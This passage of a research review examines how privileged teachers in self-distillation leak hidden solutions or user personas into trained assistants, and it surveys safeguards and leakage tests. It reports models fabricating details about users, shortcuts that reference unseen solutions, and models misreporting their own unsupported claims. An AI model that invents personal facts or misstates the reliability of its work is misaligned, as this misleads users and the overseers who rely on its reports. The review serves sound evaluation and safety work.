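In *Not Yet in the Profile*, Kim, Shah and Wang (2026) gave the teacher all of a user's recorded future behaviour. Their learner maintains a short written profile that another model uses to predict book ratings, choose film tags or answer LaMP-QA questions. New behaviour is often ambiguous. In their example, a fantasy fan gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five, which could mean that the user is losing interest in fantasy or only that the user likes drawing guides less. The learner can keep such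 interpretations in a buffer, which is not shown to the predicting model, until later behaviour resolves the ambiguity.

A teacher that can see the future gains nothing by waiting, just as the recipe oracle gained nothing by asking. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the teacher separately instead of using a plain copy of the learner. GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger model, wrote example updates for both roles, but saw the user's future only when writing the teacher's. They kept an update if it improved the next predictions. They also kept it if it left those predictions unchanged but recorded something in the buffer or in the learner's rules for that user, so the teacher's examples could include waiting. After training on these examples, the learner received both a reward for better predictions and token-by-token guidance from the teacher.

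On the book data, the trained learner added 942 entries to the buffer and 153 to the profile. On this study's version of LaMP-QA, which uses a different judge from GRASP's, the full method scored 0.416. Hiding the future from the teacher lowered this to 0.385. Using the untrained model for both roles, as in ordinary self-distillation, gave 0.369, the same as no training. Reverse KL scored 0.416 and forward KL 0.399, which fits the hobby calculation. However, Kim and colleagues trained only one model per setting, so differences of this size could be chance.

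Kim and colleagues also instruct the teacher not to write facts that appear only in the future. Without that instruction, the score fell to 0.392. With or without it, the learner never named a future item word for word on the two datasets they checked. This test for leakage is direct but narrow, because a profile that recorded an interest in Norse myths before the user had shown any would still pass.

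### Teachers that already know the answer

Better measurements of how such a teacher changes a learner's habits come from mathematics. The reported gains are real but uneven. Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on up to 30,000 problems with worked solutions and tested them on three mathematics contests. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned on solutions | Reinforcement learning, best checkpoint | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best checkpoint |
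|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |

The smallest model improved clearly, but the 4B model had gained almost nothing by step 100. The best-checkpoint columns overstate both methods' results because they use each method's most favourable checkpoint. Robert and Qader point out that such a contest may have only 30 questions, so one question changes the score by more than three points.

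For models trained to reason at length before answering, Robert and Qader report much worse results. They cite Kaur and colleagues (2026), who found relative losses of up to 17%, which would take a model from 60% to about 50%. Mutual information may explain these losses. A teacher with the solution in its prompt rarely needs words such as "wait" and "maybe", so it grades them negatively. But the learner doesn't have the solution, and it uses these words when it checks a step or tries another approach. According to the review, Kaur and colleagues also found fewer points at which the reasoning could change direction, and another team found that models that express less uncertainty do worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

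The learner can also become more accurate on a single attempt while solving fewer problems across repeated attempts. In an experiment on Qwen3 8B by Nicolicioiu and colleagues, cited by Robert and Qader, the model's success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 71.9% to 73.4%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts (pass@16) fell from 83.6% to 78.5%. The hidden text was drawn at random from the learner's own correct solutions. Common methods were drawn more often than rare ones, so training made them even more common, and the model stopped solving some problems that only a rare method solves.

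First-hand evidence on hesitation is more mixed. Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason at length before answering. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, trained Qwen3 4B with thinking mode off and measured the share of its answers that contained "wait". The share fell from 31.6% to 18.2% with a teacher that also had thinking mode off, but rose to 47.0% with a teacher in thinking mode. Both teachers had the same solutions in their prompts. A teacher that knows the answer therefore does not always make the trained model hesitate less, because the teacher's way of writing also matters.

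When both teacher and learner used thinking mode, accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points across three model sizes, and answers became 18% longer. The added length complicates the explanation that the learner simply stopped hesitating, because that should have made its answers shorter.

### Unrelated solutions and wrong answers

The experiments by Li and colleagues also raise doubts about how much the hidden content contributes. Zhao and colleagues trained with the learner's thinking mode off and the teacher's on, then tested the learner with thinking on. Li and colleagues used the same setup and measured a rise in accuracy from 53.5% to 56.2%. When they removed the solution from the teacher's prompt, accuracy still reached 55.4%. About 1.9 of the 2.7 points therefore came from copying the same model in another mode, and the remaining 0.8 could be noise.

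They then kept both models in the same mode and varied the hidden text. One version contained only the correct final answer, and another contained a different problem with its solution. The table shows the average change in accuracy across five models, in percentage points.

| Hidden text | Training answers of up to 256 tokens | Training answers of up to 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 | −1.0 |
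| Solution to an unrelated problem | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Correct final answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

The unrelated solution did as well as the relevant one with longer training answers, and better than the correct answer in both cases. But it still lowered average accuracy slightly, so its advantage was mostly that it did less harm. It did help one model, Qwen3 1.7B, whose accuracy rose from 34.0% to 36.8% with the unrelated solution, compared with 35.3% for the full one.

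Giving the teacher a wrong answer had about the same effect as giving it the correct one. On problems with whole-number answers, Qwen3 1.7B's score rose from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to 42.2% with wrong ones. The score of OLMo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model from another family, fell from 63.5% to 57.4% with correct answers and to 58.9% with wrong ones. Robert and Qader note that even random training signals can improve Qwen models at mathematics, an effect that earlier work did not find in OLMo. A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned from the hidden text.

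These controls also limit what the mutual-information account can explain. An unrelated solution contains no information about the problem, so a perfectly rational reader would ignore it and every grade would be zero. Instead, over ten models, the average divergence between teacher and learner was 0.054 with the unrelated solution, 0.108 with the full one and 0.016 with the correct answer. The formula still describes the grade, but it measures the effect of the whole prompt, including its style and length, and the solution's content may account for only a small part of that effect.

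How well the method works also depends on the model it starts from. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3 4B on worked solutions, it scored 34.7%. Self-distillation then reduced this to 2.0%, and only 3.4% of the model's answers still had the required format. Reinforcement learning from the same starting point left accuracy at 33.7%. Self-distillation is attractive mainly because it needs far less compute. Fifty steps of training in mathematics took 0.7 to 2.2 GPU-hours, compared with 114 to 280 for reinforcement learning. The smallest Qwen3 model gained about as much from either method, while the two larger ones lost accuracy with self-distillation.

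### From known answers to hidden preferences

A mathematical problem determines its answer, so a learner that reasons well enough can reach the teacher's answer on its own. Self-distillation in mathematics can therefore succeed by teaching the learner to reason better. But reasoning alone can't establish whether Zara sails, and for hidden preferences like this, self-distillation can only teach the learner to use clues in the request and history, to ask, or to guess. The recoverability rule from robotics separates using clues and asking from guessing.

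The percentages from mathematics don't apply to personalisation. A 17% loss in contest accuracy can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would invent a pet. The fall in pass@16 means the model is less likely to find a rare route to a correct answer in 16 attempts, but a person who wants interview advice doesn't read 16 versions of it. Advice may similarly converge on what suits the most common kind of user, but the three personalisation studies don't measure this.

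The result with unrelated solutions doesn't carry over to preferences either. In mathematics, replacing the hidden text often made little difference, while in GRASP, shuffling the criteria removed the whole gain. A contest problem needs a new answer, which an old solution doesn't contain, whereas LaMP-QA scores an answer by how well it covers the same kind of material that the teacher saw in training. Hidden content therefore matters more for preferences, which makes the method more useful there but also means more can leak into the trained model.

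The direction of the divergence may also need to change. Zhao and colleagues got their best results in mathematics with forward KL. GRASP also uses forward KL, but its published loss omits the cap. Li and colleagues found no clear winner. Qwen3 4B lost 30.3 points with reverse KL and only 4.4 with forward KL, but four of the seven models did better with reverse. In the calculation above, forward KL is the direction that lets a learner keep guessing hobbies. A developer who adopts it for its results in mathematics could therefore be choosing the riskier setting for private facts.

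The effect of a teacher with no uncertainty should carry over. A learner's uncertainty shows up as "wait" or "maybe" when a problem is hard, and it should show up as a question when a user's needs are unclear. A teacher with the persona in its prompt would give both low grades. The bone-marrow answer, which no longer invites the user to clarify, fits this prediction, but it is a single example. A developer could test this prediction by counting clarifying questions in responses to the same ambiguous requests before and after training, and by comparing a teacher that has the user's real persona with one that has a stranger's.

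## Which safeguards keep the oracle's advantage out of the learner?

A developer can limit what the oracle contributes to the training data, how far its advice departs from what an uninformed expert would do, what it sees, or how closely the learner follows it. Most of the safeguards below come from mathematics and agent tasks, where the hidden information is a solution or the location of an object. Some of them are less protective when the hidden information is a user's persona.

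### Letting the oracle score but not write

In STaR-GATE, the oracle's gold response affects which conversation the learner trains on, but the learner is not trained to write that response. Andukuri and colleagues' ablation, in which training on gold responses eliminated the gain in win rate, is still the most direct evidence for any safeguard against leaking hidden preferences. Keeping gold responses out of the training targets takes almost no extra work, because response regularization already has the learner write its own answers.

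The oracle's knowledge can still affect training through the choice of conversation, because that choice may reward a lucky question. Scoring each question across many users would remove most of that luck but would require simulating more replies.

A similar split is possible for single tokens. *DemoPSD* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy in *Self-Distilled RLVR* as using the informed teacher only to set the size of each update, so the direction has to come from the reward for the whole answer. With personas, this would protect the learner only if the reward were sound. If a judge rewarded an answer to Zara that mentioned sailing unprompted, a teacher with her persona would make the update for "sailing" especially large.

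*Self-Distilled RLVR* also gives a reason to stop training early. In ordinary self-distillation, the model referred to the unseen solution steadily more often over 100 training steps, but its accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20.

### Keeping the expert close to an uninformed one

Choudhury and Sodhi (2024), in *Better Than Your Teacher*, let the oracle write training text but restrict how it uses its knowledge. Their method, LEAP, trains agents for tasks such as ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent might have to find a mug, heat it and put it in a cabinet. It works in rounds:

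1. The learner plays the game without knowing where anything is.
2. Where it fails, an expert that knows the location of the relevant objects rewrites its reasons and actions.
3. The learner trains on the corrections and plays again.

The expert's prompt tells it to use the hidden information without revealing it. In one example, the learner searches drawer after drawer for a phone that is on a desk. The expert advises searching the desks first because phones are often there, without revealing where this one is.

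The theory behind LEAP describes a trade-off. Let $J$ be the total reward over $T$ steps, $\pi^E$ the expert and $\pi$ the best learner from the training rounds. Then

$$\frac{J(\pi)}{T} \;\ge\; \frac{J(\pi^E)}{T} - H\,(\epsilon + \gamma),$$

where $H$ reflects how costly it is to recover from a mistake and $\gamma$ is the average regret of the training procedure, which should shrink over the rounds. The realizability gap $\epsilon$ measures how far the expert's action probabilities lie from those of the best policy that sees only the learner's history. It is an average $L_1$ distance (the sum of the absolute differences), taken over the situations where it is largest. More hidden information improves the expert's own performance but can also widen this gap.

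Limiting the KL divergence would control the gap directly. If the expert stays within $\delta$ nats of the best uninformed policy at every step, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that $\epsilon \le \sqrt{2\delta}$. In the recipe case, suppose a sensible uninformed expert asks about the user's diet 90% of the time and offers each of the two recipes 5% of the time. An oracle that always gives the right recipe diverges from this policy by $\ln 20$, or about 3.0 nats. Under a limit of 0.1 nats, the oracle's best policy is to ask roughly 86% of the time and give the right recipe otherwise.

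A learner would score about 0.85 by copying the limited oracle, 0.5 by copying the unlimited one, and 0.86 by copying the uninformed expert. The limit therefore prevents nearly all the damage, but the hidden information doesn't help the learner.

In ALFWorld, hidden information helps because the expert's corrections teach the learner where objects are usually found, and these patterns hold across games. GPT-4o also searches likely places first, but Choudhury and Sodhi explain that its assumptions about where things are come from internet text and don't always match the game.

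The experiments use the wording of the prompt, rather than a numerical limit, to control how much of its knowledge the expert uses. Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five prompts that encouraged the expert to use progressively more of its knowledge, and trained a learner for one round with each. The learner succeeded 73.1% of the time with the most cautious prompt and 91% with the middle one. With the least cautious prompt, the expert wrote object locations into its reasons, and the learner's success rate fell from its starting 65.7% to 5.2%.

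With GPT-4o as the expert and a moderate prompt, the results after several rounds were:

| Task | Learner before LEAP | Learner's best round | GPT-4o without hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household game (ALFWorld) | 65.7% | 91.8% | 65.7% |
| Online shopping, score out of 100 | 29.4 | 61.8 | 58.4 |
| Shell commands | 60.3% | 71.8% | 71.3% |

The learner was Llama 3 8B in the first two tasks and Llama 3.1 70B for the shell commands. In the household game, its success rates in successive rounds were 91.0%, 83.6% and 91.8%. When the expert was a copy of the learner given the hidden information, the success rate also reached 91.8%, after two rounds. Playing many games and generating long corrections use the most resources.

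The method lets an expert use private knowledge to choose an action and then find a general reason for it, a weakness that would matter more for an assistant. The expert might advise Zara to go sailing because "many people find it relaxing", although it would not give June the same advice. The advice doesn't explicitly reveal anything about Zara's persona, but the choice of sailing still depends on it. A developer could test for this by checking whether an expert that hasn't seen the persona would make a similar suggestion.

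Kim and colleagues' ban on writing facts that appear only in the user's future is a simpler restriction of the same kind.

### Showing the teacher less

A teacher that grades tokens can't leak hidden information that isn't in its prompt. Robert and Qader report an experiment by Yu and colleagues that compared five conditions for the teacher: the final answer, hints for each step with the calculations carried out, the same hints without the calculations, a summary of the hints, and no hidden information. On C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, the learner scored 59.5 when the teacher had the final answer, 63.0 when it had no hidden information, and 71.3 when it had the step-wise hints without the calculations. However, the teacher was a stronger model than the learner, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the two differ only in the information they have.

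In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a comparison in which teachers and learners started from the same weights. They condensed each worked solution into a named strategy, a framing of the problem that doesn't commit to a method, or just a problem category. The table shows average percent accuracy on three mathematics contests, using the best checkpoint for each.

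| Hidden text | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Named strategy | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
| Framing | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Final answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

A category of about 18 tokens did better than a solution of about 657 tokens for the two larger models, though not for the smallest. The final answer alone did about as well as the full solution for the larger models, so the poor result in Yu and colleagues' experiment may not apply to self-distillation. The differences are small, and the figures for strategies and answers come from single runs. The average gains for framings and categories in the larger models persisted across three runs.

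Such hints take extra work to write and can still reveal the answer. The prompts prohibited stating the final answer, but a model-assisted audit found that 1.4% of the named strategies revealed it in some form. When the smaller Qwen3 8B wrote them, the share rose to 4.2%.

Better accuracy also doesn't prove that the learner used the hidden text. Shrestha and Tessier (2026), in *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained Qwen3 8B with thinking mode off in both teacher and learner. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 35.6% to 59.5% when the teacher saw the correct solutions, but to 67.6% when it saw solutions to other problems. A ranking of hidden texts by the learner's accuracy may therefore partly reflect how each text changes the teacher's writing.

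Another option is to show the teacher a correction of the learner's own attempt. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) use a critic model that treats the reference solution as an answer key, not as the required method. If the final answer is wrong, the critic copies the correct steps and replaces only the mistaken claim, in the learner's style. The teacher then grades the attempt with this critique in its prompt.

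Robert and Qader report that accuracy was 5.27 points higher with the critique than with the full solution, and 16.11 points higher than with reinforcement learning. The full solution changed the teacher's predictions at every token, including in steps that were already correct, while the critique changed them mainly where the learner had gone wrong. The method requires a capable critic, and for an assistant the critic would also need different instructions. If the critic replaced a wrong guess about Zara with the truth from her persona, the correction would contain a private fact. The critic could replace the guess with a question instead.

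*SAPD* (2026) shows the teacher only the step of the reference solution that matters at the current position. A similar rule for personas would reveal each fact to the teacher once the user had mentioned it. Hwang and colleagues take a related approach, in which the teacher and learner both read a shared estimate of the user.

*One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) hides different parts of the solution several times and averages the teacher's predictions. This raised accuracy from 82.1% to 86.7% on one contest and from 57.3% to 66.7% on another. The paper shows that this average is already the target of forward KL training, so the benefit comes from a steadier signal. Averaging over all the personas that fit a conversation would also leave the target unchanged, so the learner in the earlier hobby example would still name a hobby 81% of the time.

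The abstract hints seem more promising for preferences. In the recipe case, the hint could be that the user's diet matters, with the diet itself left out. A teacher with only this hint has a reason to favour a response that asks about the diet, which a teacher that already knows the diet lacks. None of these papers tests such hints with users.

### Correcting the signal

A developer can also give the teacher the full information and then reduce its effect on the learner. In *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026), one teacher sees the complete solution and another sees only its first half, without the final answer. Zhang's method, AR-OPD, starts from the partly informed teacher and adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the two:

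$$\log q_\lambda(v) = \log q_{\text{part}}(v) + \lambda\big(\log q_{\text{full}}(v) - \log q_{\text{part}}(v)\big) - C$$

Here $C$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\lambda$ is 0.6 by default. The review by Robert and Qader prints the formula with plain probabilities, which would protect private facts much less. Suppose the fully informed teacher gives "sailing" a probability of 0.3 and the partly informed one gives it 0.0005. Mixing plain probabilities gives 0.18, while mixing logarithms gives about 0.02 before rescaling, which is still more than 40 times the partly informed teacher's value.

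Zhang counted shortcuts in 5,000 answers to mathematics problems, using rules that flag signs such as references to an unavailable solution. At the end of training there were 18 with AR-OPD and 23 with full information, which is the reported 21.7% reduction. A difference of five answers could easily be chance. The averages over 21 checkpoints, 7.5 and 13.0, are better evidence, though they come from the same training runs. Both final counts were well above their averages, so AR-OPD didn't prevent shortcuts from becoming more common late in training.

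Across seven tests in mathematics, programming, science and medicine, AR-OPD averaged 70.3, compared with 67.9 for full information and 65.2 for partial information. The mathematics results partly depend on the choice of $\lambda$. AR-OPD scored 74.6 on one test with $\lambda = 0.8$ and 57.5 on another with $\lambda = 0.6$. With 0.6, it scored only 71.6 on the first test, barely above the 71.0 for full information. The method needs two teacher calculations at each position, and Zhang tested it on only one model, Qwen2.5 7B.

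Shen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Purified OPSD*, try to identify the part of the signal that comes from the solution alone. They run the untrained model with three different prompts: the problem and the solution ($p_T$), the solution without the problem ($p_R$), and the problem without the solution ($p_0$). The learner then trains towards

$$p_{\text{target}}(v) \propto p_0(v)\,\frac{p_T(v)}{p_R(v)}.$$

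If the solution makes a token likely whether or not the model is given the problem, $p_T$ and $p_R$ are about equal and the correction disappears. The full method also limits extreme ratios. In the two models the researchers analysed, the part of the ordinary signal that came from the solution alone was larger than the whole signal, because the rest partly cancelled it.

Purified OPSD raised average accuracy over the untrained model by 1.5 to 4.2 points in all eight combinations of four reasoning models and two training sets. Ordinary self-distillation lowered accuracy in seven of the eight. These figures use the best checkpoint on each test, which favours both trained versions over the untrained one. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* instead compared three sizes of Qwen3 after exactly 100 steps. The gains were smaller, at 0.74 to 1.86 points, while ordinary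 self-distillation lowered accuracy by 1.92 to 3.57 points.

The correction also preserved the learner's use of hesitation words such as "wait" and "maybe". Ordinary training reduced their number in Qwen3 8B's test answers from about 73,000 to 40,000, while training with the corrected target kept it close to its original level. The extra calculations added less than 10% to the training time.

For hidden preferences, the subtraction would remove irrelevant details but could keep relevant ones. Suppose Zara, who works on a mountain, asks about an interview, and the answer begins "First, check your". A model given her persona but not her request might give "internet" a probability of 0.01. Given both, it might give 0.2, because someone who works on a mountain will probably interview by video. The ratio is 20, so the correction makes "internet" much more likely even if Zara never said where she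 works. In mathematics, the learner can work out whatever follows from the problem, but it can't work out where a user lives from an interview request.

DemoPSD, the method of Li, Shi and colleagues, decides at each token how closely to follow the teacher. Its target is a weighted geometric average of the teacher's and learner's distributions:

$$p_{\text{target}}(v) \propto p_T(v)^{1-\alpha}\, p_S(v)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 2\alpha_{\max}\big(\sigma(\beta d) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

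The disagreement $d$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. When they agree, $\alpha$ is zero and the target is the teacher's distribution. As they diverge, the learner's own predictions get more weight, up to the cap $\alpha_{\max}$, so the teacher always has some influence on the target.

On science questions, DemoPSD improved accuracy over 16 attempts by up to 4.2% compared with reinforcement learning and ordinary self-distillation. The learner's predictions also stayed more varied, with entropy at least a third higher than under ordinary self-distillation. Li, Shi and colleagues prove only that the method reduces the rate of leakage. If one hidden text appears repeatedly, the target equals the learner's distribution only when the learner matches the teacher, so training still moves the learner towards the teacher, but more slowly.

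Disagreement is also an imperfect sign of leakage. If Zara has mentioned her job and the learner overlooks it, the teacher may disagree strongly and be right. DemoPSD would weaken that useful correction just as it would weaken one based on a private fact. To tell the two cases apart, a developer would have to check whether the conversation supports what the teacher favours.

### Evidence and settings

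None of these studies tests the three corrections to the teacher's signal with hidden preferences, and Zhang lists human preferences as future work. The table includes the safeguards from earlier sections that researchers did try with user data.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle scores, learner writes (Andukuri and colleagues) | Copying private details | Win rate of 72% at its peak, against 50% with gold responses | **Hidden preferences**, simulated users |
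| Scoring a question across many users | Rewarding lucky guesses | Calculation only; Paster and colleagues' related method worked in games | Games; untested in dialogue |
| Shared estimate of the user (Hwang and colleagues) | Teacher knows more about the user than the learner | Win rate of 66.6%, against 63.4% without it, on facts from past conversations; no leakage count | **Hidden preferences** |
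| Ban on facts from the user's future (Kim and colleagues) | Writing down facts too early | Score of 0.416, against 0.392 without the ban | **Hidden preferences**, recorded behaviour |
| Constrained expert (Choudhury and Sodhi) | Corrections the learner can't justify | 91% success with moderate use of hidden information, 5.2% with unrestricted use | Agent tasks |
| Step-wise hints (Yu and colleagues, reported by Robert and Qader) | Answers that give the teacher no reason to deliberate | 71.3, against 63.0 with no hidden information | Exam questions, stronger teacher |
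| Abstract hints (Tian and colleagues) | Dependence on one particular solution | Up to 1.6 points better than the full solution; worse for the smallest model | Mathematics |
| Error-aligned critique (Kara and Ersoy) | Changes to steps that were already correct | 5.27 points better than the full solution | Mathematics |
| AR-OPD (Zhang) | Shortcuts based on the unseen solution | 18 shortcuts in 5,000 answers, against 23 | Mathematics; accuracy also in programming, science and medicine |
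| Purified OPSD (Shen and colleagues) | Signal that comes from the solution alone | 1.5 to 4.2 points above the untrained model at the best checkpoint | Mathematics |
| DemoPSD (Li, Shi and colleagues) | Following the teacher where hidden information changes its predictions most | Accuracy over 16 attempts up to 4.2% better | Science questions |

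## How can leakage be detected, and do the results hold for real users?

Most of the evidence for these safeguards is accuracy scores and win rates, which don't measure how often a trained model makes up details about its users. To find that out, a developer has to compare the model's answers with what users said.

### Checking every claim

The most direct test is to split each answer into individual claims about the user and label each claim as supported or unsupported by what the user said. The developer runs this test on the same requests before and after training with an oracle and compares the share of unsupported claims.

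Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) published a large claim check of this kind in *The Personalization Mirage*. Each of their 150 test users has a profile of 15 attributes but reveals only three facts, typically an occupation and one or two hobbies. A model uses these facts to write six texts, including a dating profile, a gift recommendation and a description of the user's apartment. Claude Opus 4.7 then sorts the claims in these texts into four groups. Grounded claims restate what the user said, and reasonable claims add one common-sense inference. Stereotypes rely on assumptions about the user's job or demographic group, and fabrications have no basis. Stereotypes and fabrications count as unsupported.

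The judge may use the full profile only to flag contradictions. A claim that goes too far beyond the three facts counts as unsupported even if the profile confirms it. On a sample of 400 claims, a human annotator agreed with the judge 95% of the time about whether a claim was supported. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the profile influenced borderline decisions. A developer could avoid this by having one judge decide whether each claim is supported without seeing the profile, and a second judge use the profile to check whether the claim is true.

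Across the 12 models tested, 35% to 49% of claims were unsupported. By task, the average ranged from 27.0% for gift recommendations to 57.8% for apartment descriptions. The study didn't examine training with an oracle, so these figures are a baseline, not evidence of leakage. If a learner's rate is 40% after training, that is within the range for the tested models, and the training may have done no harm.

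A test of this size can detect fairly small changes. Each model wrote 900 answers with about 13 claims each. If the claims were independent, a rate of 40% would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. If all the claims in an answer were right or wrong together, the standard error would be 1.6 points. Even then, a five-point difference between two models would be unlikely to arise by chance.

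The developer should also count unsupported claims per answer, because training can change how much the learner writes. GPT-5.4 nano had a higher share of unsupported claims than Gemini 3.1 Pro (37.6% against 35.1%), but it made far fewer claims overall, so its answers contained fewer unsupported claims each, about 3.3 compared with 5.1 for Gemini.

Comparing models by their own reports of unsupported claims was misleading. Qwen3 8B classified 13.0% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classified 48.7% that way. Across the 12 models, those that reported fewer unsupported claims tended to make more of them (a rank correlation of −0.60, though with so few models the uncertainty interval includes zero). Self-reports were more useful for finding a single model's worst answers, so they could help a developer decide which answers to inspect first. They are a poor way to compare a learner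 before and after training, because training may change how strictly it labels its own claims.

Asking models directly what they can infer about a user also misses much of the problem. When Sun and colleagues did this and asked for evidence, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the inferences incorrect. A developer therefore needs to test the learner on ordinary requests.

### Swapping the persona and removing the replies

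The learner never reads the persona, so swapping personas behind an unchanged conversation shouldn't affect its answers. To test this, a developer can run the same conversation through the test program with Zara's persona and then with June's, sampling 50 answers each time. Another model then guesses which persona belongs to each answer. It should be right on 40 to 60 of the 100 answers. A much higher score would mean the test setup passes information about the persona to the learner.

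STaR-GATE's setup includes the user's first name in the learner's prompt, and the name alone may suggest the user's gender or origin. Replacing it with "the user" removes that clue. However, a learner that invents a python for every user would pass the persona swap, because its answers wouldn't depend on the persona. STaR-GATE's random-persona control serves a different purpose, because it changes the replies the learner reads.

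A developer can look for inventions of this kind by keeping the learner's questions, replacing every reply with "I'd rather not say" and asking the learner for an answer. The user has then revealed nothing beyond the request, so almost any personal detail in the answer is unsupported. A good learner would give general advice or explain what it still needs to know.

The learner's questions can suggest details. If it asks "Do you still sail?", it may later treat sailing as a fact. Repeating the test without the questions would show how much they contribute. Li, Wu and Meng, and Kong and colleagues, also removed or masked replies, but to calculate training rewards.

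In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) asked models about plausible events that weren't in the user's history and scored how well the models resisted confirming these false memories, out of 100. With no stored memory of the user, GPT-4o mini scored 68.5, while three other models scored between 26 and 37. Models can therefore confirm events they have no record of even without a persona-reading oracle, which is another reason to test the untrained model too.

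### Comparing confidence with accuracy

A developer can also ask the learner how likely each of its claims about the user is to be true, then check the claims against the persona. After grouping the claims by stated probability, the developer calculates the expected calibration error:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of claims in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. If the learner from the hobby example reports 95% confidence each time it names one of the ten equally likely hobbies, the error is 0.85.

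A learner's token probabilities can be a correct 10% for each hobby even when it writes "since you love sailing" as though it were certain. The developer should therefore measure the confidence that the learner states, rather than its token probabilities. It is better to ask for this confidence in a new prompt that contains only the conversation and the claim, because a learner that rereads its own answer may treat that answer as evidence.

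The developer can't check every claim against the persona. Zara's persona doesn't include whether she has a python, so the developer would have to leave that claim out or use a more detailed profile. Leaving out many such claims could make the learner look better than it is.

### What a judge with the persona rewards

GPT-4 wrote STaR-GATE's gold responses and also judged the answers. As judge, it was given the persona but not the conversation, so a made-up detail that happened to match the persona could count as good personalization.

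| | The user said it | The user didn't say it |
|---|---|---|
| **The persona confirms it** | Remembered fact | Lucky invention |
| **The persona doesn't confirm it** | New fact from the user | Unconfirmed invention |

The judge's information leads it to favour the top row, but the learner deserves credit for using the left-hand column. The simulated Zara's difficulty with plain language belongs in the bottom-left cell.

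A second judge that is given the conversation would separate these cases. If the first judge prefers an answer because of a detail that the second finds unsupported, the model probably made the detail up and happened to be right. A developer can also give the judge a different user's persona. If the trained model still wins as often, its advantage probably comes from general quality or style rather than a better fit to the user.

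Other common measures miss leakage. The log-probability score doesn't depend on the learner's answer, and a coverage score like GRASP's doesn't penalize invented claims. Pass@k can detect a loss of variety but not false claims about the user.

### The order of the answers

The judge's choice can also depend on which answer it reads first. The average win rates that Dou and Liu reported hide large differences between the two orders:

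| Learner | Win rate when its answer came first | Win rate when its answer came second |
|---|---|---|
| STaR-GATE | 82.00% | 65.67% |
| DPO alone | 73.66% | 49.00% |

For STaR-GATE, the judge's verdict must have changed with the order of the answers in at least 16% of pairs. With DPO alone, the learner looks clearly better than the untrained model in one order and no better in the other. In another of the preprint's tables, the judge seems to favour the second answer. One version of TO-GATE won 71.08% of comparisons when its answer came first and 84.35% when it came second. Because the bias varies between tables, a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount.

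Andukuri and colleagues randomised the order of the two responses, which works well for the average win rate. With 300 comparisons and a bias of this size, even a 55:45 split between the two orders would shift STaR-GATE's win rate by only 0.8 points. Judging each pair in both orders takes twice as many judgements but also shows which verdicts change with the order. A developer testing for leakage could have people review those pairs. Neither method helps with lucky inventions, because the judge still doesn't see the conversation.

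### Simulated users are easier to help

STaR-GATE and TO-GATE used only simulated users. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people in 165 customer-service tasks. Both groups played the same customers and talked to the same agent, GPT-5.2.

The simulators were wordier and more polite than people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of human messages, and 49.0% were polite, compared with 15.3%. Simulators also tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers immediately, whereas a person might just ask for help with a return. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. On an index of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

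Simulated raters also overrated the quality of the interaction. GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness higher than people did, by 55% of the scale's length, but rated its task completion slightly lower.

Real people are also less consistent than simulated users. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) collected conversations from people and simulators in almost identical settings and found both similarities and significant differences. *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* (2026) found that simulated conversations differ substantially from human ones in how often speakers contradict themselves or fail to cooperate. Public recordings of human group conversations come mostly from government meetings and debates, so that comparison may not apply to someone asking an assistant for advice.

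These differences could make leakage worse with real users. A simulated Zara answers every question in full sentences drawn from her persona, but a real applicant might reply "something technical, I think" and ignore the next question. The learner would then have less information but still tend to write personal advice, so it might invent more details. This is a prediction, because Zhou, Sun and colleagues didn't count invented details.

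### Training with simulated users and testing with people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether gains from simulated conversations carry over to people. As in STaR-GATE, the simulated user and the judges knew the user's goal, but the assistant didn't. They trained copies of Qwen2.5 3B by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulator. One simulator was a model instructed to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

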